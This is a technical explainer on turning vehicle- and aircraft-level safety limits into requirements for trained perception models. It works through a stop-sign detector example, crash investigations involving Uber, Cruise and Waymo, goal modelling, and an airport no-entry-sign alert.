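ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends both standards to AI. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle, who allocate safety requirements to the AI system. The AI system's developers refine these requirements until they can train and test a model against them. They also define the input space, meaning all the situations and sensor data the system must handle.

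Hawkins summarises the rules for this step. Developers must be able to trace each refined requirement to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also give reasons why the refined requirements are adequate. If the system meets these requirements for only part of the input space, such as in clear weather, developers must report this to the vehicle's engineers, who can then add another barrier or restrict the car's use. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers should also draw on general properties such as robustness and on weaknesses that appear in operation.

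The document contains no numbers. ISO considers it impossible to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's risk criterion has already been converted into error rates for the AI component, while ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this. ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. In October 2026, it registered a project for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will contain the general requirements.

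### The missing calculation

In the BSI example, an analysis under ISO 26262 determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The system's architect then considers how many video frames the camera captures of each sign, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how far away it has to start braking. The resulting first safety requirement is that the model must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

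Hawkins publishes neither the permitted number of misses nor the calculation that leads to 95%. The permitted number could not come from ISO 26262's tables either, since they give only a grade. This number matters because even at one miss per 1,000 miles, a car that covers 10,000 miles a year would run ten stop signs a year unless something else caught the error.

Werling and colleagues do publish such a calculation, for a stopped vehicle that juts into the lane in a traffic jam. They chose the figures for clarity, not realism. The car meets this situation once in 50 hours, always crashes if it fails to react, and one crash in ten is fatal. They allow this hazard one fatal crash in a billion hours. With *p* for the probability that the car fails to react:

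0.02 per hour × *p* × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁹ per hour, and therefore *p* ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may fail in one of 2 million such situations. The limit of one in a billion hours for this hazard is a choice. It is a tenth of the rate for human drivers, who cause ten deaths in a billion hours in the example's invented accident statistics. The classes for the same hazard (severity 3, exposure 2, controllability 3) add up to 8, which gives ASIL B, a middling grade, even though the numerical requirement is very strict.

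The same calculation works for stop signs. Suppose a car passes one stop sign an hour, one in 100 missed signs leads to a crash, and one in ten of these crashes is fatal. With the same limit, the car may miss at most one sign in a million. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one missed sign every 30 million miles.

Other sources can help the camera achieve this. BMW's example uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and the car brakes if two of the three detect the obstacle. But a radar cannot read a stop sign, so the obvious second source is a digital map. If the map contains 999 of every 1,000 stop signs, the camera can be allowed to miss one sign in 1,000, provided it is no more likely to miss signs that the map lacks than other signs. That condition is doubtful for temporary signs at roadworks, which are often absent from maps and may also be dirty, crooked or in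 unusual places.

A record that only links the 95% to the permitted number of misses doesn't show that 95% is enough. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 research survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins, recommends "satisfaction arguments", which explain why the requirements at one level suffice for the level above. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that derives requirements for trained models systematically.

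### Pictures and signs

A requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames doesn't determine how many signs the car will miss entirely. At 50 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 173 frames of the sign in that time, and the model may miss the sign in about nine of them. If those nine are scattered over the approach, the car still stops without difficulty. But suppose the car approaches 20 signs, and the model detects 19 of them in every frame and the twentieth, half hidden by a branch, in none. The model still meets the 95% requirement, but the car runs one stop sign in 20. To find out which case is closer to the truth, engineers have to know how errors in successive frames are related.

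The frames are not equally important either. Suppose the car needs one second to decide and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h it needs about 62 metres to stop, which leaves 18 metres, or 39 frames, for detecting the sign. In these frames the sign is farthest away and hardest to detect. A model that misses every fifth sign in all 39 frames, and makes no other errors, misses only 4.5% of all frames. It meets the requirement, although the car has to brake harder than intended at one sign in five.

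Slow traffic distorts the figure further. A car that waits for a minute in a queue 40 metres from a stop sign records 1,800 pictures of it, as many as it would record in total while approaching ten signs at 50 km/h. One easy sign can thus make up for several missed ones. A requirement per sign would avoid these problems. For example, the model could be required to detect 999 of 1,000 signs by the time the car has to brake.

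The 80-metre range depends on the car's top speed and the state of the road, which are part of the intended use, and on its brakes and decision time, which are part of the system constitution. Hawkins names these factors but gives no values. With gentle braking and one second for the decision, 80 metres is enough up to about 58 km/h (36 mph). At 60 mph, the usual limit on British country roads, the car would need more than 200 metres. If the car is to drive there, its designers have to demand a longer range or accept harder braking.

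Abbaspour and colleagues have the same problem with units in their own example. The component that checks whether the car is on a suitable road must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It makes at least five checks a second, or 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in those checks, so the limit of one false classification is 1,800 times as strict.

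### False detections and the 1.2 metres

If the model detects a stop sign that isn't there, the car brakes for no visible reason and the car behind may hit it. On a road without a stop sign, the model therefore "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

This second safety requirement is ambiguous. It probably means that the model must report no stop sign in more than 99% of these frames. At 30 frames a second, it could still report up to 18 false signs a minute, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. Waiting for several detections helps against brief errors, but an advertising board that shows a stop sign will probably cause false detections in frame after frame. The requirement could also mean that the model must not report a false sign with a confidence above 99%. A model that reports stop signs everywhere with 98% confidence would then be acceptable.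 Developers and testers who read the requirement differently would build and test different things.

The tolerable number of false detections depends on the traffic behind the car, how many similar-looking objects stand beside its roads, and what other information the system has. Hawkins suggests that the car could use its GPS position to estimate whether a stop sign is likely at that spot.

The third requirement is to locate each sign to within 1.2 metres. The car needs the position to work out which traffic a sign applies to. If it mistakes a sign on a motorway exit for one on its own lane, it may brake abruptly in fast traffic. The tolerance depends on how close together the lanes and signs are, so one that suits a wide junction may be too loose for a narrow one.

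### One score for three requirements

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one that developers can train for. The model's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90.

The score is based on precision, the share of reported signs that are real, and recall, the share of real signs that the model reports. The model draws a box around each presumed sign and attaches a confidence to it. Testers compare this box with one that a person drew, dividing the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together. The detection counts as correct if this ratio, called the "intersection over union", exceeds a set threshold, often 0.5. The testers then go through the detections from the most to the least confident and calculate precision and recall after each. Recall rises as they go down the list, while precision tends to fall. The average precision is the area under the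 curve of precision plotted against recall, and is 1 for a perfect model. The "mean" is the average over all kinds of sign, so it makes no difference if stop signs are the only kind.

A model can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still fail the first safety requirement, which is detection in 95% of frames. Suppose it finds the sign in 92% of frames, finds nothing in the other 8%, and never raises a false alarm. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, so the average precision is 0.92. Average precision also covers every confidence threshold, but the car uses only one. If its makers set that threshold too high, the car will miss many signs that the model found in the test with lower confidence.

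The score covers the position requirement less well. If a sign is 75 cm wide, a box that is 1.2 metres too far to the side doesn't touch the true box at all, so the score is stricter than necessary in this direction. But the car also needs the distance to the sign, which it might estimate from the size of the box. A box that is 41% too wide and too high covers twice the correct area, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The detection can still count as correct, even though the car would place a sign that is 80 metres away at 57 metres, an error of 23 metres.

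Hawkins is aware that the score needs justification, and proposes that developers calculate distances from the pictures and show that a box that fails the score also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. But developers need to show the converse, that every box that violates the 1.2-metre requirement also fails the score, because otherwise a model can pass while its positions are wrong. Keeping the three requirements and testing each one separately would be simpler. The score could still help developers choose between models during training.

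According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, even high recall does not translate directly into safety. Missing a speed limit sign matters less on an empty road than on a busy one, but recall counts both misses equally. According to the listing for DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, work began in June 2026 on an ISO technical report that might help.

### Bad weather and German roads

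The model must reach 0.90 under the conditions in which the car will drive. Hawkins's simplified table has four levels each of rain and fog (none to high) and four of glare (none, or an angle of 0, 30 or 60). It also has three levels each of daylight, obscuration (nothing, 10% or 50% of the sign hidden) and damage to the sign. All these conditions come from the intended use. The system constitution can remove some of them, because a component in front of the model rejects pictures that are too dark or noisy and can trigger a safe state.

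The requirement does not specify whether the model must reach 0.90 at every level or only on average. If it scores 0.96 at the three lighter levels of fog and 0.72 at the densest, the average is 0.90.

From the required score and the table, Hawkins derives five requirements for the data:

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| The pictures represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
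| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Pictures from Germany, minus the signs that the UK doesn't use |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, including hidden parts | Training for the people who draw the boxes, and random checks |
| Equal numbers of samples for every sign in the UK regulations | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, surplus speed limits removed |
| Samples for every viable combination of conditions in the table | Synthetic fog, glare and rain where real pictures are lacking |

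The first requirement depends on the car's construction and includes a suitable resolution. Hawkins notes that the pictures should also reflect where the camera sits on the car. The second requirement depends on the country where the car is used. A collection for Britain needs British signs, so removing the German ones is not enough. Germans drive on the right, so their stop signs mostly appear at the right-hand edge of the picture, whereas British ones mostly appear on the left. Mirroring the pictures would move the signs to the correct side but reverse the lettering.

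The fifth requirement is the hardest to meet. The table allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The collection has about 52,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign, or about 1,200 of each kind if evenly distributed. That is less than one picture of a stop sign per combination, even before Hawkins sets a fifth aside for testing. Some combinations hardly ever occur, but one picture of a combination would reveal almost nothing about the miss rate anyway. Developers therefore have to fill many gaps with synthetic pictures. In the example, formulas produce the fog and a generative AI model produces the glare and rain. A detector trained on these pictures may still fail in real rain, even if it learns to cope with the artificial kind.

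### The haze test

The developers train many candidate models, starting from a network used in a self-driving truck. They keep those that meet the requirements on the internal test pictures, and choose the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms. With many candidates tested on the same pictures, some will pass by luck, so the final check uses new pictures collected by people outside the development team. These include combinations that are difficult for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

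Fog is especially hard for the car's camera, so the model must detect stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The testers add more and more artificial haze to the pictures until the model's score drops below the limit. The chosen model scores at least 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

A haze setting of 0.5 is hard to relate to real road conditions because Hawkins does not convert it into metres of visibility or into the "low", "medium" and "high" of his table. He also reports no test of human drivers in the same haze. The result can show that one model performs better than another, but not that the model is as good as a human driver or in what weather the car may set off.

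Expressing visibility in metres would also make the test comparable with the required detection distance of 80 metres. If fog hides everything beyond 40 metres, no camera can detect a sign at 80 metres, however well the system is trained. The car could slow to about 39 km/h, from which it can stop gently within 40 metres. Or its makers could restrict the intended use, as Hawkins suggests, so that it drives only up to a certain level of fog. In both cases the car has to measure visibility. This adds a safety requirement for another component, which must not mistake dense fog for light mist.

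### What a pedestrian looks like

A stop sign is relatively easy to specify because regulations define its shape, colour and lettering. The concept of a pedestrian, like that of the hand at the saw, has no such definition, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins say that nobody can fully specify it. Developers define it through training pictures instead.

The definition then depends on the people who label the pictures. They may disagree with each other about a cyclist who has dismounted or a child in a pushchair, and even with their own earlier labels. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people sorted the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels matched. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a model most needs clear examples in the doubtful cases. A tool that helps labellers structure their categories made the labels more consistent.

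Salay and Czarnecki, whose work the survey discusses, propose a partial specification, in which developers write down what they can about a pedestrian and leave the rest to the data. They might describe the body as a wireframe of jointed limbs, or state that a person stands on the ground and does not vanish from one picture to the next. Testers can check the system against these statements without relying on the labels. The car can also check some of them while driving. If a pedestrian vanishes and nothing is in the way, the car can treat this as an error and slow down.

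These checks also have gaps. A wireframe of a walking adult fits a wheelchair user badly, and a rule about vanishing does not help with a person the model never detected. If developers loosen the rules to include every unusual case, the rules also fit lamp posts and shop-window dummies. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, it is difficult to define how much partial specification is enough, and monitoring during operation has to cover what the specification leaves out. However, a monitor can only report deviations from what someone has specified.

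## Driverless-car crashes that exposed missing requirements

The stop-sign derivation starts from a listed hazard. If a hazard is missing from the list, no one derives or tests a safety property for it, so the car can meet all its requirements and still kill someone.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) through Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed from the car's data what the software had taken her for, in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

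| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stands still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stands still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stands still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stands still, partly in the car's lane |
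| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" assigned to its class. The software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept restarting its prediction for a woman who had been walking towards the car's lane the whole time.

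The software assigned pedestrians a crossing goal only near a crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background paper to the investigation, the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. This assumption alone does not explain the crash, because the software could still have extrapolated the jaywalker's path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one. The two missing properties were predicting that people may cross anywhere and remembering where an object has been when its class changes.

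When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently. The designers had objectives for avoiding collisions and needless braking, but none for making an unavoidable collision less severe.

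Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman at that moment. If it had started braking at once, within its own limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The reduction is small because the software also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber later raised this limit to 20. With the higher limit and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

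Uber relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But Uber had also removed other safeguards. It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other.

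Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. It trained its operators to handle them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers in traffic. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Accident records would not have revealed the hazard, though. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and an Uber car struck something in only two of them, a bollard in one and a parked car in the other.

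After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, kept an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, where the car doesn't need to look as far ahead, so this is weak evidence that false alarms would not increase at 45 mph.

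### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against a red signal when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

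The protected value was again a pedestrian's life and health. The car did have an objective for after a collision, which was to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on characteristics of the collision, such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. It misclassified this collision as a side impact. Nobody had ensured that the car would stay still whenever a person might be underneath it.

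Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car had tracked the woman for over half a minute and lost her two seconds before hitting her. It braked because something occupied the road ahead, which the software treated as a possible person. The lidar could not detect her properly so close to the bodywork. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

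The technical investigators found no hardware or software fault, which makes this a functional insufficiency in the sense of ISO 21448. In their analysis of the first impact, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, they concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. The car could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, but it sent the brake command half a second later. It had predicted the paths of the other car and the pedestrian, but it checked only whether either would cross its own path, not whether the two would collide with each other.

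Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which is understandable as a judgement about this exact chain of events. Cruise later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so the chance of having seen at least one such collision was between about 5% and 40%. But how often such collisions occur also depends on how many miles the whole fleet drives. If the 950 recalled units each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks.

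Cruise said that with the software update, the car would have remained stationary. Koopman wants a more general property, that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, must be unambiguous before the car moves after a collision. That would probably require better sensing around and beneath the car. A simpler property would be that after any collision that might involve a person, the car stays stopped until a human releases it. The existing car could have met this one, since it already treated the obstacle as a possible person, and remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact.

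Standing still also carries risk, because a stationary car can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already drawn criticism for cars that got stranded in traffic. These risks are a reason to keep the wait short, but long enough for somebody to look at the pictures.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled the software of 3,067 cars because it could let them drive past such buses. In Atlanta, a car had stopped and then driven around the front of a bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by late November, several after Waymo had updated the software. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

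This hazard was foreseeable because traffic law addresses it. Developers also knew about it. In 2018, according to the NTSB, the tablet in Uber's test cars already let operators tag an encounter with a stopped school bus as an event of interest.

The school-bus law protects children who are not yet visible, such as one about to step out from behind the bus, so an objective not to hit detected pedestrians is not enough. The car also has to stay stopped while children may cross, even if the road looks empty. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle in Atlanta. If so, the rule worked only while the signals were in view. The car would need to treat a stopped school bus as loading until it has detected that the signals are off.

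### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

In 1997 the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated three kinds of statement that engineers easily mix up. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world, for example that the car hits nobody. A specification describes what the machine must do, such as braking when its software predicts a pedestrian in its path. Domain assumptions describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between them as

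*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions *D* hold and the machine meets its specification *S*, the requirement *R* must follow. When an assumption is false, a machine that meets its specification can still violate the requirement.

Uber's assumption resembles a traffic rule, since Arizona law forbade pedestrians to cross where the woman crossed. But a law describes how people ought to behave, and only observations of how they actually behave belong in *D*.

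Bennaceur and colleagues build on KAOS, an established method of goal modelling. Engineers draw a tree with a goal such as "pedestrians can cross safely" at the top. They divide it into subgoals until each one falls to a single component, and write down the assumptions on which each division depends. Then they look for obstacles, meaning conditions that would prevent a goal from being met. A simple way to find some is to negate each assumption:

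| Case | Assumption | Obstacle | Property needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | People cross at crosswalks | Someone crosses elsewhere | Predict crossings anywhere, and keep an object's history when its class changes |
| San Francisco | The software knows where a struck person is | The person is under the car | Stay put until somebody has ruled this out |
| School buses | The signals are visible | The car approaches at an angle that hides them | Treat a stopped bus as loading until the signals are visibly off |

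The San Francisco obstacle is defined without reference to a second car. Cruise staff argued about how likely it was that another driver would throw a pedestrian into a Cruise car's lane, but a person can also get under a car in other ways, such as by tripping or falling off a bicycle. An engineer who starts from the goal "do not move with a person underneath" can derive the property without thinking of any of these scenarios.

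### Searching for failures in simulation

For machine learning, Bennaceur and colleagues add a search for failures. A grammar lists the possible road users, surroundings and behaviours, and an evolutionary algorithm combines them into simulated scenes, favouring those in which the car collides or brakes wrongly. Engineers discard scenes outside the intended use, group the remaining failures into obstacles, and then change the system, the requirement or the assumptions.

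In a simulation of a car that brakes for pedestrians, the original detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking. In the scenes where it had failed, further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children cut the collision rate from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Training on only 50 failure examples had almost no effect. Another variant kept the original detector but made the car brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85%. That car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs.

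These samples are small, and two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 23%, at 95% confidence. Bennaceur and colleagues' explanation for late braking is also doubtful. They blame the delay from a larger detector, which found more pedestrians but took 1.6 milliseconds longer per picture. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time. The experiments show how the method works, but they don't compare it with another method or involve real stakeholders.

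A search like this would probably have exposed Uber's assumption about crosswalks, provided the grammar let pedestrians appear anywhere along the road. The changing classifications would be harder to find, because they would appear only if the real software made the same mistakes with simulated lidar data as it did with a real woman with a bicycle. To expose the failure in the San Francisco crash, the grammar would have needed to include people who fall, and the simulation would have needed to continue after the impact. Bennaceur and colleagues give a falling pedestrian as an example of something their own grammar would need to be extended to cover, and they do not claim to find every failure.

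Changing the assumptions can also fail to make the car safer. Uber could have written "no pedestrians outside crosswalks" into the operational design domain, and the logic would have been sound, but people would still have crossed outside crosswalks. Such a restriction helps only if something enforces it, such as a fence along a motorway, or if the car can detect that the condition no longer holds and respond safely.

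### When the list is incomplete

Developers have a poor defence for leaving out hazards their company already knew about, even though no list of hazards is ever complete and some accidents will always come as a surprise. Uber's training course covered jaywalkers, and the law covers school buses.

Barriers that do not depend on recognising the cause of a hazard are valuable against hazards that nobody has thought of. Cruise's car braked for occupied space after it had lost track of the pedestrian. Volvo's emergency braking could have done something similar in Tempe, and Volvo's simulations suggest that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. However, such barriers also cause more false alarms.

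Developers can also use the written assumptions to decide what to monitor once the system is in use. Uber could have counted how often people crossed away from crosswalks and how often its software reclassified an object. If only one trip in 1,000 had involved a jaywalker, 50,000 trips would have yielded 50 examples.

Near misses are far more common than collisions. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 2,759 company reports in its investigation of Cruise, which its *ODI Resume* (2025) closed. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and only five involved a collision with one. Conflict reports can show that a car drives too close to people, but they could hardly have revealed the dragging hazard, because that part of the software acted only after a collision. Developers have to test such functions deliberately, however many miles the fleet drives.

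Monitoring also requires someone who receives the reports and can stop the fleet. The remote staff who connected to the Cruise car saw the collision and the car pulling over. According to Koopman, a message that clearly described the dragging reached the company's crisis channel only six hours later. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event", and the company kept its fleet running until it paused all driverless operation 24 days after the crash. At 100 miles per car per day, 950 cars would cover about 2.3 million miles in that time. At the pessimistic end of Cruise's own estimate, the chance of a second such collision over that distance would be about one in five.

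## An aircraft alert that must recognise no-entry signs

Makers of self-driving cars have to decide for themselves how often a hazard may occur, whereas aviation regulators publish a maximum probability for each grade of severity. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center starts from such a maximum and calculates the share of images in which a neural network may miss a sign. Hawkins leaves this kind of calculation out of the stop-sign example.

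While the pilots taxi, the network checks images from a forward-facing camera for no-entry signs, which forbid aircraft to enter part of an airport. If the aircraft is heading for such a sign, the pilots get a warning in the cockpit. The protected values are the lives and health of the people on board and of anyone the aircraft might hit, for example on a one-way taxiway or on a road that crosses its path. The protection objective is to prevent the aircraft from passing a no-entry sign that nobody noticed.

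### Severity classes and assurance levels

Aviation engineers call a hazard a "failure condition". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions by their effects and sets a probability for each class. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), for smaller aeroplanes, adds the assurance levels. For its strictest class of aircraft, it sets the same probabilities as for large aeroplanes.

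| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress, possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
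| Catastrophic | Usually lost | Two or more deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |

A failure with no effect on safety has no limit or level. A catastrophic failure also may not result from a single failure, however improbable that single failure is.

The development assurance level (DAL) specifies how rigorously engineers must develop and check software and complex electronics. The letters in the table apply to a function's main system, and a secondary system may often have a lower level. The probability applies to hardware. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and focus on finding and correcting mistakes.

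The limits come from accident records. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident in poor visibility per 10,000 flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. The FAA concluded that a new design should have no more than one fatal accident caused by system failures per 100,000 flight hours. It assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, giving each a limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Larger aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents, so their limit is stricter, down to 10⁻⁹. The limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ in every class.

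That last figure, from which Pai's derivation starts, is only a reference value. According to the FAA, manufacturers don't have to calculate the probability of a minor failure, because common industry practice is good enough. But there is no established practice for neural networks, so a number is still useful as a target.

### Why a missing alert is only a minor failure

The grade "minor" follows from the system constitution, not from the damage potential of a collision on the ground, which could kill many people. Aviation grades the effect of a failure in an aircraft that otherwise works and has a crew. Pilots have to look out for signs themselves and slow down before a restricted area. The alert is a second barrier in case they are distracted. If it fails, attentive pilots stop anyway, and the aircraft loses only some of its safety margin.

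The two barriers are not fully independent, because fog, snow and low sun make signs hard to see for both pilots and cameras. Suppose pilots overlook one no-entry sign in 10,000 and the alert misses 2 in 10,000. If these errors were independent, both would miss the same sign once in 50 million times. But if the alert misses half of the signs that pilots overlook, the rate is one in 20,000, or 2,500 times as high. The alert's average miss rate over all signs does not reveal this, because pilots see most of those signs without help. The requirement should therefore include a separate limit for signs that are hard for people to see.

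Experts also disagree about the grade. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues designed the original version of the system, and Pai adopts the grade from their *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) had assigned level C to a similar system that warns the crew or brakes. Level C normally goes with major failures, for which the limit is a hundred times lower. One possible reason for the stricter level is that the paper's example was a sign where aircraft must hold until a controller lets them continue, and missing such a sign can put an aircraft in the path of another.

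### From flight hours to a single sign

The limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour applies to the whole alert, which can also fail because of the warning display, the control logic or other hardware. Engineers divide the limit among these parts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In the fault tree that Pai adopts, the network's misses may cause no more than 4 missing alerts in 10,000 flights.

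The fault tree assumes flights of four hours, so the whole alert may fail 4 times in 1,000 flights, and the network's misses get a tenth of that. It also assumes two no-entry signs per flight. This halves the figure, and the result is the limit for everything that follows:

4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight ÷ 2 signs per flight = 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign

Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

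Both assumptions describe the intended use and affect the result. An aircraft that makes one-hour flights taxis four times as often per flight hour, so its limit per sign would be 5 in 100,000. If it also encountered ten signs per flight instead of two, the limit would be 1 in 100,000. So the same network could meet the requirement on a long-haul aircraft but not on a regional one.

Pai has to depart from normal practice at this point. Fault trees usually contain random hardware failures, whereas a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai gives it a failure probability by weighting its errors by how often each image occurs:

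failure probability = Σ 1(*x*) × Pr(*x*)

Here *x* is an image, Pr(*x*) is the probability that the camera will record it, and 1(*x*) is 1 if the network gets the image wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers all possible images. The definition is sensible, but as with the frosted gauge, the value depends on the mix of images, in this case the mix of airports, seasons and times of day.

### Time for twelve images

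The system uses 12 successive images to decide whether there is a sign. Pai takes this number from the earlier design without repeating its derivation, but it is easy to check from the published figures. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 metres per second squared. The network has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away.

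- In 3 seconds, the aircraft covers 46 metres.
- Braking takes another 15.4² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 20 metres.
- This leaves 85 − 66 = 19 metres for detecting the sign, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds.

At about ten images a second, the network gets 12 images. The margin is thin because the calculation assumes very hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared. If a wet or icy surface allows only half that, the aircraft needs 86 metres for reaction and braking, and the alert comes too late even if the network recognises the sign in the first image. The designers would have to reduce the taxi speed in such weather or require a longer detection range.

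### Six detections out of twelve

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails to raise the alert if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and *M* the number of images in which it does. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of a missing alert:

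P(*M* ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7, 8, …, 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the sum looks like this:

| Images missed | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 | 220 | 0.0000002 |
| 10 to 12 | 79 | less than 0.00000001 |
| Total | | 0.00005 |

The alert would be missing at 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted 2 in 10,000. The total reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network may miss a sign in at most 10% of images. This requirement is much less strict than the limit on the alert itself.

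The designers could also choose a different threshold. The network could miss only about 8% of images if the system needed seven detections, and about 17% if it needed five. If one detection were enough, the network could miss 49%, but every brief error would then trigger a false alert. If the network falsely reported a sign in 1% of images, the system would raise a false alert in 11% of all series of 12 images with a threshold of one detection, and in fewer than one in a billion series with a threshold of six, again assuming independent errors.

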